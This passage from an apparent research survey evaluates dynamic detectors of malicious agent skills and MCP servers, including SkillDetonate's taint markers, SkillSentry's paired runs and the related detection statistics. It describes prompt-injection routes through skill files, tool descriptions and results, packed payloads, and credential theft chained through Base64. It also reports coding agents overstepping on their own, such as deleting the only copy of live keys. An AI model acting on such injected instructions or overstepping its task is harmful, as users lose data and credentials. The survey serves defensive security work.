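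Whether Sonnet's refusals are a problem depends on the detector. In Claude Code, Sonnet either carried out or refused the attack in 89 of 91 tasks, so its messages would alert a tester to nearly every malicious skill. A detector that relied on system calls would have evidence from only the 33 successful attacks. Lan and Xiao's system can use both kinds of evidence, and one of its verdicts is "harmful blocked", for cases where the agent recognises an attack and stops. But refusals can be mistaken, and in the plain setup Sonnet refused 5 of the 50 harmless tasks.

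Agents in these tests were relatively good at resisting hidden instructions and concealed payloads, but worse at resisting attacks that changed system settings, altered configuration files or misused MCP connections, because these looked like ordinary setup work. A tester who relied on one cautious agent to run skills would therefore tend to record the full effects of attacks that resemble setup, but only the beginnings of attacks that use hidden instructions or concealed payloads.

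An experiment by Zhuang and colleagues gives testers little reason to expect that permissive standing instructions will get a reluctant agent to run a payload. The researchers gave Sonnet in Claude Code the profile of an impatient solo developer who had approved destructive commands in advance and didn't want to hear about security. Refusals fell from 56 to 52, but successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31. The researchers regard this as evidence that a user's settings affect safety, but changes this small could easily be chance.

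Using two agents is probably better. A compliant agent is the most likely to run the payload, and the agent that the marketplace's customers use shows how exposed they are. *SkillAudit* similarly distinguishes a risk that exists in a skill from one that a particular agent will trigger. Testers would need to repeat the comparison as models change and report which models they used. Lan and Xiao do not name the model behind their test agent, so another team can't be sure of reproducing their 88 percent recall. Ji and colleagues suggest training a test agent to follow every instruction in a skill, much as malware analysts use forced execution to run all of a program's branches.

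## Following sensitive data from the file to the network

Once a payload runs, the trace may show a script opening a key file and then connecting to an outside server. This could be theft, but a harmless script might also read a key for one purpose and contact a server for another. The tester needs to know whether the script sent anything from the file. Taint tracking provides evidence by labeling sensitive data when a program first reads it and passing the label on to whatever the data goes into.

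### Sources, labels and sinks

*All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley) describes three rules that every taint-tracking system needs. The first determines which data gets a label (the source), the second determines how labels spread, and the third determines where the system checks for them (the sink, often the network). In the simplest scheme, the result of a calculation carries a label if any of its inputs did. If a program doubles a labelled number and adds 5, the result still has the label. A system can mistakenly label data that doesn't come from the source (over-tainting) or lose track of data that does (under-tainting).

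Malware analysts used this method before smartphone app stores existed. *Panorama* (Yin, Song and colleagues, 2007) typed text into trusted Windows programs, labelled the keystrokes, and checked whether an unknown program picked them up, as a keylogger would. It tracked every byte in the memory and disks of an emulated computer and graphed the processes, files and connections that the labels reached. It detected all the malware in the test with few false alarms, but made the computer run about 20 times slower.

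*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) made tracking fast enough for phones, where people install apps from strangers much as they now install agent skills. It tracked individual variables only inside an app's own code, and labelled whole messages between apps and whole files in storage. It slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 14 percent. In 30 popular apps, TaintDroid found 105 transmissions of labelled data, such as locations and device numbers. Enck and colleagues judged 37 of these clearly legitimate and the other 68, from 20 apps, potential misuse. The later journal version reports a similar share of suspect apps in a 2012 repeat. In both years, people had to decide whether the transmissions were legitimate, because the labels showed only that data had left the phone.

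Both systems could lose track of sensitive data when a program reproduced it without copying it, which matters more when the program's author is hostile. For example, a program can compare a secret letter with each letter of the alphabet and write down the one that matches. The written letter comes from the program's own code, so a tracker that follows copied data doesn't label it. Yin and colleagues found this pattern in ordinary Windows code for handling keystrokes and had to add a special case. Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar (2008) concluded in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment* that taint tracking is robust when it protects honest software from attack but has several difficulties when the software itself is malicious.

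### Data that passes through a model

Agents make sensitive data harder to track in two ways. First, a skill can divide a theft among several programs, so that one reads the key, another encodes or encrypts it, and a third sends the result. Searching the outgoing traffic for the key then finds nothing, and a tracker that monitors only one program can't follow the data into the next. Second, the data may pass through the language model, where there are no variables to follow.

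*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) gives three examples of the second problem. In one, a research agent follows hidden instructions on a web page to include a confidential patient note in its memo, in polished language. The memo reveals the diagnosis without repeating the note's wording. In another, a poisoned search result causes the agent to call a different tool, so the hostile text influences a decision but does not reappear in the output. In the third, an agent stores a financial forecast in its memory and uses it in a report three days later, after the first session's trace has ended.

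One solution is to give everything the model writes the labels of everything it has read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) takes this approach in its basic form and describes it as sound but possibly too conservative. For example, after an agent has read one secret, even an unrelated weather report it writes would be labeled secret.

Cai and colleagues instead estimate whether information passed through. Their tool, NeuroTaint, compares the meaning of the source with that of the output. If that comparison finds nothing, it checks whether the agent would have taken the same action without the source. On 400 scenarios, it found 93.5 percent of the flows, and 92.1 percent of the flows it reported were real. The researchers designed those scenarios around the same three problems as the tool, so it may perform worse elsewhere.

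### Instructions that appear during the run

Ji and colleagues built SkillDetonate after showing that disguised skills easily pass static scanners. The detector runs a skill with an ordinary agent and bases its verdict on what happens to files, processes and connections, not on the model's opinion of the skill.

The first problem was deciding what counts as the skill. Some malicious skills are packed, meaning that the folder looks harmless and the real instructions are stored in a form that scanners don't read. A program in the folder restores them when the agent first uses the skill. A tester who examines only the installed files, or whose agent stops after running that program, misses the malicious part.

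Ji and colleagues define a skill's runtime closure as the files delivered at installation plus every file that the skill creates in its own folder during the run. SkillDetonate watches the closure for new files whose extension, such as .md, suggests written instructions. When one appears, the system feeds its text back into the same agent session, and the agent treats it like an instruction that came with the skill. They call this step closure lift.

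Like the repairs in Runtime Skill Audit, closure lift can expose harm that few users would suffer, since a user's agent might run the unpacking program and never open the file it produced. The closure also excludes instructions that the skill writes outside its own folder, so the system would not feed them back, though writing them there might itself raise an alarm. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) notes that the closure describes what one run covered and doesn't commit the skill to a version, so the skill's contents could change later.

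### Markers in place of secrets

When a program tries to read a sensitive file, SkillDetonate's file layer returns a unique marker, such as #data1, in place of the contents, so only the marker enters the agent's context. If #data1 later appears in a command or message that the model writes, it must have come from that file. The tester can therefore follow the data through the model without access to the model's internal workings.

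Markers work best for secrets that a thief needs exactly, such as keys and passwords, and less well for documents. If a skill told the agent to rewrite a patient note in polished language, the agent would have only a marker to rewrite, and its summary might leave the marker out. The agent's messages would then contain some evidence of the attempt, but the marker would not reach the network.

Outside the model, SkillDetonate uses recorded system calls to build a graph of processes and files. A process that reads a labelled file receives the label, and so does every file it writes afterward. The graph identifies each file by its inode, the file system's internal record of the file, so renaming a file doesn't remove its label. The output has the label no matter what the process did to the input, including copying, compressing or encrypting it. SkillDetonate also labels individual pieces of text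 and data inside a process, to cover cases where a single program both encodes a secret and sends it.

This coarse rule helps against a hostile author. The letter-matching trick defeats a tracker that follows each variable, but the process that runs the trick has read the secret, so the files it writes still get the label.

### Two rules for raising an alarm

SkillDetonate compares the recorded events with two rules to decide whether to raise an alarm, because a label alone is not enough. Both rules rely on lists that the tester supplies.

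The confidentiality rule forbids sending data from listed sensitive files to an outside server unless that server is on a list of trusted destinations. The integrity rule is needed because a backdoor can do damage without reading any secrets. It treats the skill as untrusted and limits what the skill can change. After the agent has read the skill, anything the skill causes it to write must go into an approved directory, such as the skill's own folder. SkillDetonate also reports a violation if the skill installs, downloads or runs a program from an untrusted source.

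Both rules work only if their lists are right. The file organiser that sends away .json files would show its malicious behaviour only if the list of sensitive files covered auth.json. Otherwise the file layer would probably report that the file didn't exist, and the organiser would have nothing to steal. An integrity rule that let the agent write to a project's Git settings would miss the backdoor that got past Bühler and colleagues' rules.

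The list of trusted servers is a harder problem, because an attacker can open an account on a trusted service and have the stolen data sent there. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that protects agents in use and applies a stricter version of the rule. Argus lets a process without a label connect to any server on the general list, but a labelled process can connect freely only to destinations that follow from the user's own request. A language model reviews any other connection the labelled process attempts. A package registry might therefore be acceptable for an ordinary download but not for an upload by a process that has read a key. SkillDetonate could adopt the same distinction, since its testers write the user's request.

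### A credential from file to network

The following trace is invented for illustration. A skill's stated purpose is to check a project's deployment settings. Its script, check.py, reads the user's credentials for Amazon's cloud service, and two other programs encode and send them.

| Step | Recorded event | Effect on labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process 601 (check.py) opens ~/.aws/credentials and receives #data1 | 601 receives the label |
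| 2 | 601 writes #data1 to notes.tmp | notes.tmp receives the label |
| 3 | Process 602, a standard encoding program, reads notes.tmp | 602 receives the label |
| 4 | 602 writes I2RhdGEx to notes.out | notes.out receives the label |
| 5 | Process 603 reads notes.out | 603 receives the label |
| 6 | 603 opens an encrypted connection to 203.0.113.20 and sends data | The label reaches a server that is not on the trusted list |

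Step 6 breaks the confidentiality rule. I2RhdGEx is #data1 in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits. From step 4 onward, a search for the marker would therefore find nothing in the files or the traffic. The data can still be traced because each process read a file that the previous one had written.

A skill could also tell the agent to open the credentials file itself and send its contents to the same server in a "diagnostic report". The model would then copy #data1 into the report, and the marker would link the report to the file. In both cases, the attacker would receive a worthless string instead of the credentials.

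A legitimate deployment skill might produce almost the same trace, because it must send credentials to the cloud provider to log in. SkillDetonate would flag the skill as malicious unless the provider's servers were on the trusted list. Even if they were, the login would fail because the provider would reject the marker.

### When harmless data gets the label

The rule that tracks a credential through an encoder also labels unrelated data, a problem called over-tainting. For example, a reporting skill might read a settings file containing a password, draw a chart of monthly sales, and upload the chart to a website. The chart doesn't contain the password, but the process that drew it had read the settings file, so the rule labels the chart and the upload looks like theft.

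This problem gets worse the longer a process runs. *HADES* (2024), which concerns attacks on company networks, calls it dependency explosion, in which a tracker assumes that everything a long-running process produces depends on all its earlier inputs. An agent is a long-running process. In Argus, each command's output returns to the agent, so after one command has read a key, the agent and every command it then starts carry the label for the rest of the session.

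Some trackers spread their marks even more widely. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent's influence through processes and files, and when a child process ends, it passes the child's mark to the parent. This keeps a short-lived helper connected to the agent that started it. But Cui and colleagues point out that a mark doesn't necessarily mean that any data moved.

Tracking individual values inside each process would remove many false links, but *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that this slows programs by a factor of two to ten or more. Tracking values would also make the analysis vulnerable again to letter matching and similar tricks.

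Another option is to divide the work among several agents so that labels spread less. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated such groups in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. An agent that received sensitive information kept the label permanently, and the researchers measured the share of tool calls that ended up labeled. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of through intermediaries, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. Adding agents also reduced the spread, but in some arrangements the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. None of these designs stopped the spread, and the researchers conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

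Over-tainting is less of a problem in a sandbox test than in a system that monitors an agent all day, because the run lasts minutes, labels start only from listed files, and the tester destroys the machine afterward. But if the agent reads a labelled file, its own process gets the label. The server that hosts its language model presumably has to be on the trusted list, because otherwise the agent's next request to the model would look like a leak.

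### Detection rates

Ji and colleagues first tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, a research benchmark in which 150 skills contain malicious instructions for the agent. They left out attacks that work by deceiving the user. They tested each skill in its original form, in a rewritten form that changed how its suspicious parts looked, and in a packed form. They also tried another research team's disguise. For comparison, they ran a scanner from the network company Cisco and asked SkillDetonate's agent and model whether each skill was malicious. The table gives percentages.

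| Detector | Original | Rewritten | Packed | Other team's disguise | Harmless samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate | 98.0 | 96.7 | 95.3 | 89.3 | 2.0 |
| Cisco scanner | 64.0 | 5.3 | 24.0 | 84.7 | 11.3 |
| Agent asked for an opinion | 55.3 | 52.0 | 78.7 | 38.0 | 14.0 |

SkillDetonate averages 96.7 percent over the first three forms and 94.8 percent with the other team's disguise included. The Cisco scanner did worst on the rewritten skills, unsurprisingly, since Ji and colleagues had tuned the rewriting against it. It also flagged 30 percent of the harmless skills in packed form, because a program that unpacks hidden files looks suspicious to anyone reading it. SkillDetonate flagged none of these, because unpacking harmless files breaks neither rule.

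As in Lan and Xiao's rewriting experiment, nobody designed the disguises to evade the dynamic detector, so the results don't show how SkillDetonate would perform against an author who had studied its lists and labels.

SkillDetonate flagged 3 of 150 harmless samples, a false-positive rate of 2 percent. The 150 samples appear to be only 50 different skills, each in three forms. SkillDetonate flagged one of the 50 skills in their original form, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 10 percent.

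Ji and colleagues then used MalSkillBench, a collection that includes 703 malicious skills found in the wild. They kept the 622 whose harm they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. The payload had to run on Linux, work without outside components and have an effect visible in system calls. A skill that delivered only a Windows trojan, as some of the ClawHavoc skills did, would fail the first condition.

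SkillDetonate caught an average of 87.3 percent of the 622 skills: 87.6 percent in original form, 83.8 percent rewritten and 90.5 percent packed. The Cisco scanner's detection rate fell from 98.6 percent on the originals to about 10 percent on each disguised form. Oddly, SkillDetonate did better on packed skills than on the originals, possibly because closure lift puts the restored instructions directly in front of the agent, which might not have opened an ordinary file containing the same text.

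Ji and colleagues consider 87.3 percent a lower limit on recall because engineering obstacles led to the exclusion of some skills. This would be true only if SkillDetonate, once adapted, caught the excluded skills at least as often as the others. The current version caught about 545 of the 622 originals, which is 78 percent of all 703 skills if the 81 excluded ones count as missed. A marketplace that ran SkillDetonate unchanged should expect recall closer to 78 percent if its malware resembled the collection.

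The wild collection contained no harmless skills, so SkillDetonate's false-positive rate on a real marketplace is unknown. If 80 of every 1,000 skills there were malicious, and SkillDetonate detected them at the same rate as the 622 originals, it would raise about 70 correct alarms. It would also raise about 18 false alarms if its false-positive rate were 2 percent, or 92 if the rate were 10 percent, more than the correct ones.

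### What labels and closure lift contribute

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Ji and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the SkillJect test.

Without taint tracking, SkillDetonate judged a skill by its final action alone, such as a connection to an unknown server. Average detection fell only slightly, from 96.7 to 95.8 percent, and rose slightly on skills in their original form. But false positives rose from 2 to 16 percent, or from 3 harmless samples to 24. In this test, taint tracking therefore did little to find malicious skills and mainly helped clear harmless ones that read a sensitive file or used the network without sending the file's contents anywhere. That is a considerable benefit for a marketplace, where most skills are harmless and someone has to look into every alarm.

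It also suggests that over-tainting was not a serious problem on these samples, because tracking could not have removed so many false alarms if labels had spread to most of the harmless skills' output. Over-tainting could still be a serious problem in longer tasks or with skills that use credentials more often.

Removing closure lift had the opposite effect. Detection stayed at 96 percent or above for original and rewritten skills but fell from 95.3 to 30.0 percent for packed skills. The agent ran the unpacking program but in most cases never acted on the unpacked instructions. In the remaining cases, it presumably opened the new file on its own, since the cover text links to it. False positives fell from three samples to one, perhaps because the agent carried out fewer instructions overall.

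### Why some malicious skills got through

SkillDetonate missed about 77 of the 622 wild skills in their original form, mostly because the test agent read a malicious instruction but didn't follow it. The agent might decline to download and run a program, or decide that a condition in the instructions didn't apply. The other misses occurred because services or accounts were unavailable or the test reached its time limit.

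Ji and colleagues attribute the first cause to the nature of written instructions and the others to their test equipment, and they conclude that none is a flaw in SkillDetonate's design. This is a little generous, because using an ordinary agent and replacing keys with markers are both design choices. A payload that has to log in with a stolen key before doing anything else will fail if the key is only a marker. A tester could give such a skill a working key to a throwaway account, but the key would need its own label, because the agent would no longer have a marker in its context for SkillDetonate to follow.

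## Comparing runs with and without the skill

A labelled secret that reaches an outside server shows that data left the machine, but not that the skill was responsible. The agent may have sent the data because the user's task required it, or on its own initiative. A tester can separate these causes by running the same task again without the skill. If the agent opens the same credentials file both times, the skill is probably not the reason it opened the file.

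### What agents do without being told

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked four coding agents to tidy up a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, .env.old, held the only copy of the passwords and keys for a live service. Three of the four agents deleted .env.old, although the request was harmless and nothing in the folder told them to. If a tester had been trying out a cleaning skill, the deletion would have seemed to be caused by the skill.

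*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of agent framework and model on harmless tasks, with 500 runs per combination. The agent overstepped in 19.5 percent of the 10,000 runs, for example by copying live passwords from a settings file into a database script. That average is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the test system steered its runs toward scenarios that had already drawn the agent toward overstepping. The differences between combinations matter more to a tester, because Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex overstepped in 4.8 percent of runs and OpenHands with GLM-5 in 57.2 percent. The framework accounted for 56 percent of the variation and the model for 21 percent, so a control run in a different framework would be a poor comparison.

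The wording of the task can also affect how often an agent oversteps. When Qu and colleagues removed a passage that specified what the agent could touch, Claude Code's rate of overstepping rose from 0 to 17.1 percent on otherwise identical scenarios.

Investigators often explain an agent's behaviour by having a person or a language model read the record afterward. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that this shows only a correlation. To support a claim about cause, the investigator should restore the same state and rerun the agent, changing only the suspected cause.

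### A contract and a list of suspicions

SkillSentry, which Li and colleagues published in August 2026, bases its tests on such a comparison. It first writes a capability contract, which lists the resources, operations, targets and output that the advertised task requires. A language model infers the contract from the skill's description, the user's inputs and any policy set by the organisation that will use the skill. The contract for a document formatter would cover reading the chosen document, but not searching for access tokens. A skill can't widen its contract by requesting a permission that the task doesn't need.

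SkillSentry then reads the skill's instructions, scripts and dependencies for anything that might exceed the contract. It turns each suspicion into a test plan that states a possible trigger, the action it should set off, why that action would break the contract, and what evidence would show that the action had finished. Each part of the plan must cite something in the skill's files. A reviewer model called the semantic critic discards plans that the cited text doesn't support, but it doesn't judge whether the skill is malicious.

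In a test plan for the file organiser that sends away .json files, the trigger would be a .json file in the folder and the action would be an upload. The reason would be that tidying a folder doesn't require an upload, and the evidence would be a completed transfer. A test plan predicts a specific action, whereas Lan and Xiao's profile lists what a skill could access.

### Two worlds and four runs

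SkillSentry prepares two environments for each plan. The ordinary world contains only what the task needs. The decoy world, which Li and colleagues call a honey world, starts from the same state and adds the smallest extra resource the suspected behaviour requires, such as a marked credential. If a run shows that another condition is missing, SkillSentry adds it in the next test, but only if both the source and the trace support the change.

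The agent performs the task in each world once with the skill and once without it, with the same instructions and budget for all four runs. The decoy world needs a control run because the agent can respond to a decoy even without the skill. A planted credentials file closely resembles the traps that Qu and colleagues used to catch agents overstepping on their own.

Within each world, SkillSentry discards every completed effect that also occurred without the skill. It keeps an effect that is new, has a different target or outcome, or leaves the files in a different state. It then compares the remaining effects in the two worlds to check whether the decoy triggered additional effects.

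In oura-briefing, one of the skills that Li and colleagues tested, the cleanup helper is described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirms. The helper's script doesn't check for confirmation and runs a recursive delete command on two temporary locations. Skill Vetter, a skill that uses a language model to review other skills, relied on the description and rated oura-briefing as normal. SkillSentry put marked files in the cleanup folder and ran the task without confirming any deletion.

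| | Ordinary world | Decoy world, with marked files |
|---|---|---|
| Without the skill | Expected: no deletion | Observed: the files remain untouched |
| With the skill | Expected: the helper finds nothing of value to delete | Observed: the helper opens two marked files and deletes files from the target folders |

The published case gives results only for the decoy world, so the ordinary-world entries are what the design would lead one to expect.

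A verifier then checks that the effect occurred only with the skill, that it finished, and that something in the skill's files explains it. A failed command or the agent's own account is not enough evidence. SkillSentry repeated the deletion test and got the same result. For some findings, a final review checks whether the advertised task needs the effect. This review can only clear a skill. If a run never reaches the suspected behaviour, SkillSentry reports the test as unresolved.

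The oura-briefing case is stronger evidence of a broken promise than of malice. The script's targets appear to be the skill's own temporary folders, and an author who forgot to write the confirmation step would have produced the same result. In another published case, a monitoring dashboard advertised as read-only had a setup script that let every user of the machine write to a shared log folder, which careless programmers often do too. Both skills came from SkillTrustBench, which is described in Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) and has a separate category for insecure code written without harmful intent. A marketplace might reasonably reject both skills, but the runs alone don't justify calling the skills' authors attackers.

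The control run also adds little in the oura-briefing case. Without the skill, the cleanup script isn't on the machine, so it can't delete anything. A record of system calls would already show which script was responsible for the deletion. Control runs are more valuable when the payload is a written instruction that the agent carries out with its own tools, because the system calls then look the same whether the skill or the agent was the source of the action.

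### Detection rates

Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry with seven configurations of existing scanners. Their main measure, F1, combines recall with precision, the share of flagged skills that are malicious. F1 is twice the product of recall and precision divided by their sum, so a detector scores well only if both are high. The table gives percentages for three of the eight detectors.

| Detector | SkillTrustBench: F1 | SkillTrustBench: harmless flagged | MalSkillBench: F1 | MalSkillBench: harmless flagged |
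|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSentry | 96.08 | 4.15 | 96.43 | 2.33 |
| Skill Vetter in OpenClaw | 89.27 | 49.48 | 97.44 | 3.88 |
| Cisco scanner with a language model | 88.30 | 53.68 | 81.66 | 38.78 |

On MalSkillBench, Skill Vetter scored one point higher than SkillSentry without running anything, but the two scores don't seem to come from the same skills. Skill Vetter's figures fit the full collection of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills described in *MalSkillBench* (2026), but no whole number out of 3,944 gives SkillSentry's recall of 94.74 percent. SkillSentry's figures do fit a test in which it caught 54 of 57 malicious skills and flagged 1 of 43 harmless ones. In a test that small, one more correct detection would have almost closed the gap, so the result doesn't show which detector is better.

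The SkillTrustBench figures have a similar problem. SkillSentry's precision, recall and false positives imply about 95 harmless skills for every 100 malicious ones, while the other scanners' results imply about 42. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* counts cases labelled "suspicious" as positives, which gives a ratio close to 42, but counting them as harmless would give about 95. If Li and colleagues counted them as harmless when scoring SkillSentry, its recall under the leaderboard's rule would be only about 70 percent. They may instead have used a smaller and more balanced sample. Neither explanation would account for the whole difference in false positives, which is more than tenfold.

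SkillSentry's 99.5 percent recall on a third collection is weak evidence that it can detect hidden functions. For *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues collected 200 skills that advertise purposes prohibited by AI companies' usage policies, such as fraud or surveillance. They treat the user as the attacker, and they released the SKILL.md files without scripts. A skill that openly offers to commit fraud does what it advertises, so it breaks a capability contract only if the contract includes a policy against fraud. The collection also contains no harmless skills, so a scanner could reach 100 percent recall by flagging everything.

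SkillSentry may have flagged some of these skills for an unrelated reason. EmotionWise, for example, sends text to an online service that scores emotions. SkillSentry accepted that request but reported that the skill also read local files and credentials and ran two shell commands. Li and colleagues don't say which credentials it read, and programs often have to read their own access key to use an online service.

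The tests on disguised skills are closer to the problem of hidden functions. SkillSentry had the highest F1 against each of the four disguises, averaging 93 percent. Against Ji and colleagues' rewriting method, it caught every malicious skill but also flagged 18 percent of the harmless ones (consistent with 9 out of 50), its worst result on harmless skills. In a marketplace with 80 malicious skills per 1,000, those rates would produce 80 correct alarms and about 166 false ones. Against another disguise, it raised no false alarms but missed 24 percent of the malicious skills.

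Li and colleagues also tested otherwise harmless skills into which an attacker had inserted a harmful function. SkillSentry's average F1 fell to 86 percent, while SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that reads the files with the help of a language model, scored 90 percent. But SkillSpector flagged 29 percent of the harmless skills, compared with 4 percent for SkillSentry.

### Running a skill without knowing what to look for

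Li and colleagues removed the parts of SkillSentry one at a time to measure what each contributes. Removing the source analysis reduced detection by far the most. With only unguided tasks left, SkillSentry detected 2 percent of the skills in HarmfulSkillBench, and its recall was 8 percent on SkillTrustBench and 4 percent on MalSkillBench, the two mixed collections.

Li and colleagues describe only their cost measurements as sampled, but these percentages are consistent with a small sample of 25 malicious and 25 harmless skills from each mixed collection, plus 50 skills from HarmfulSkillBench. If so, the unguided runs caught 3 of the 50 malicious skills sampled from the mixed collections, while reading the files without running them caught 41. Even with a generous allowance for chance, the unguided detection rate is below about 17 percent.

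Li and colleagues attribute the failure to hidden triggers that ordinary tasks rarely satisfy. *SkillHarm*, a benchmark of attacks through skills, supports this explanation. Many of its attacks appeared to fail because the agent never engaged with the poisoned file, not because it resisted the attack.

SkillSentry's rules may have made the result worse. Its verifier accepts an effect only if something cited from the skill's files explains it, and that requirement would be hard to meet in a test without source analysis. SkillDetonate, which judges effects without matching them to a suspicion drawn from the source, caught 87 percent of the real malicious skills in its test. The two experiments used different skills, so they don't establish how well unguided runs can work.

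The experiment is much less informative about the control runs. Without them, the average false-positive rate rose from 3 to 10 percent, as one would expect if the detector attributed the agent's own actions to skills. But the 10 percent is 5 of 50 skills, and the 3 percent for the complete system comes from a different set. Removing the verifier appeared to raise false positives to 34 percent, but that is the average of 18.18 and 50 percent, which are consistent with flagging 2 of 11 and 1 of 2 harmless skills.

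The final review can only clear skills, so removing it should leave recall unchanged or raise it, but recall fell from 96 to 76 percent on SkillTrustBench. Removing the review can't have caused that drop directly. The smaller sample may have been harder, or the agent may have behaved differently the second time. Either would also affect the measured contributions of the control runs and the decoys.

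### Differences that arise by chance

Comparing a run with the skill to one without it works best if the agent would otherwise do the same thing both times. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports three identical rounds of a database test. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent passed all three times or failed all three times on 93 percent of tasks, compared with 78 to 79 percent with DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that two rounds can have nearly the same success rate but different results on many individual tasks, so an overall score can hide this instability.

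*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency of outcome from consistency of trajectory, meaning that the agent takes similar steps in a similar order. Comparing paired runs requires both. An agent might finish a task correctly in both runs but happen to open a settings file only in the run with the skill. Subtracting the other run's actions would then leave the file access as an apparent effect of the skill, even though the skill didn't cause it.

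SkillSentry's false alarms may reflect such variation. In the tests of Ji and colleagues' two disguises, each scanner that uses fixed rules flagged the same share of harmless skills both times, which suggests that both tests used the same harmless skills. SkillSentry flagged 18 percent of them in one test and 8 percent in the other, so at least five of the 50 skills got a different verdict the second time.

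Repeating the runs reduces false alarms but makes the test more likely to miss a real payload that fires only some of the time. Suppose an agent opens a credentials file in one run out of five, whether or not the skill is present. With a single pair of runs, there is a 16 percent chance that it opens the file only in the run with the skill. If the tester flags a behavior only when it appears in all of three runs with the skill and none of three without it, the chance falls to 0.4 percent. But a real payload that fires in half of its runs would satisfy this rule at most one time in eight.

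A tester could also save the machine's state just before the agent reads a suspicious instruction, then continue with and without that instruction. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* recommends this kind of control. It removes differences that arise earlier in the run and can identify the responsible instruction rather than only the skill as a whole. The agent's behavior may still vary randomly after the restart.

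Subtracting the control run's actions can also hide a real payload. If the agent deletes .env.old on its own in the control run, an identical deletion caused by the skill will be subtracted. An attacker who knew how the test agent usually behaves could choose a payload that imitates that behavior.

### Simulated services

A language model simulates some of the services in SkillSentry's worlds, so the tester does not have to build a working mail server or payment system for every skill. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a test of such simulators, cites earlier evidence that models predict a program's results less accurately as the number of interdependent changes grows. A simulated mailbox might confirm that it has deleted a message and later list it again.

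Such errors are a particular problem for paired runs because a difference between the simulator's responses can look like an effect of the skill. The run with the skill may also make more requests than the control run, which creates more opportunities for inconsistent responses. Lan and Xiao's fake applications largely avoid this problem because their responses are predictable, but someone has to write each application in advance.

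### A contract based on the author's own description

The rule stops authors from widening a contract through permission requests, but they may still be able to widen it through the task they advertise. If the file organiser's description offered to "send unusual files for expert review", the contract might allow the upload. A promise can also narrow the contract. In the oura-briefing case, deleting the same temporary files would probably have been within the contract if the author had never promised to ask for confirmation. An honest author who promises a safeguard and forgets to build it can therefore fare worse than one who promises nothing.

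Malicious written instructions are especially hard to tell apart from harmless ones. *MalSkillBench* notes that harmless skills also give the agent a role, rules for responding and a goal for its output. A reviewer has to decide whether those instructions serve the advertised task, and existing detectors are unreliable at this.

SkillSentry's results also depend on which model interprets the contract. On SkillTrustBench, its F1 ranged from 82 to 96 percent across the models tested. Scores averaged 93.6 percent when the same model generated the tests and judged the evidence, compared with 73.9 percent when two models split the work. Li and colleagues conclude that testers should use the same model for both. But if a second model often reads the contract differently, the contract may be too vague to support a confident verdict, and a judge that shares the first model's misreading can't correct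 it. A person could check the contract before the runs start, which would probably take far less time than checking the skill or its traces.

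## Testing tool servers call by call

SkillSentry infers one contract for a whole skill. An MCP server lists each of its tools with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts, so a tester can be more precise and compare every call with the stated purpose of a single tool.

A tool server is a separate process that exchanges structured messages with the host, so a tester can record each request and reply without altering the server. The tester can also call a tool without an agent, which isn't possible when a skill consists only of written instructions. But calling tools directly exposes only some of the ways a server can do harm.

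### Code, descriptions and results

A malicious server can hide its payload in a tool's code, which runs when the agent calls the tool. It can also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before it calls any tool, or in the result of a call.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 114 malicious servers to compare these routes in *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*. They combined 19 routes with six goals, such as stealing data or planting a backdoor, and ran each server five times in up to seven combinations of host and model. Malicious code in a tool or a start-up command succeeded every time. Descriptions containing instructions to misuse the host's tools succeeded in 40 to 67 percent of runs in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, but never in Anthropic's Claude Desktop. Similar instructions in a tool's result succeeded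 less often in Cursor, in 3 to 63 percent of runs.

Splitting the attack between tools worked better. In one version, the agent follows one tool's description and adds the path of a sensitive file to another tool's arguments. The second tool's code does harm only when it receives such a path. This version succeeded in 67 to 100 percent of runs. A tester who called the second tool directly with ordinary arguments would see nothing wrong, so the test needs an agent that reads the descriptions.

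### The 120-server study

Early scanners covered these routes unevenly. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (September 2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues divided attacks into 12 categories according to the part of the server that carries them, and generated ten malicious servers for each category. The scanner mcp-scan, which concentrates on tool descriptions and possible data flows between tools, detected four of the 120 servers, and all four had poisoned tool descriptions.

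AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent, did better. It uses a language model to read code and configuration. It caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code, but only two of the ten with harmful tool results and none of the ten with deceptive information about the server. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50.

The generator assembled the 120 servers from a pool of 37 malicious parts and a larger number of harmless ones. The servers were therefore not independent attacks, and a scanner that missed one part could miss several servers for the same reason. The study still shows how easily an attacker can produce variants, since ten tools and ten resources (data that a server offers for reading) are enough for more than a million combinations.

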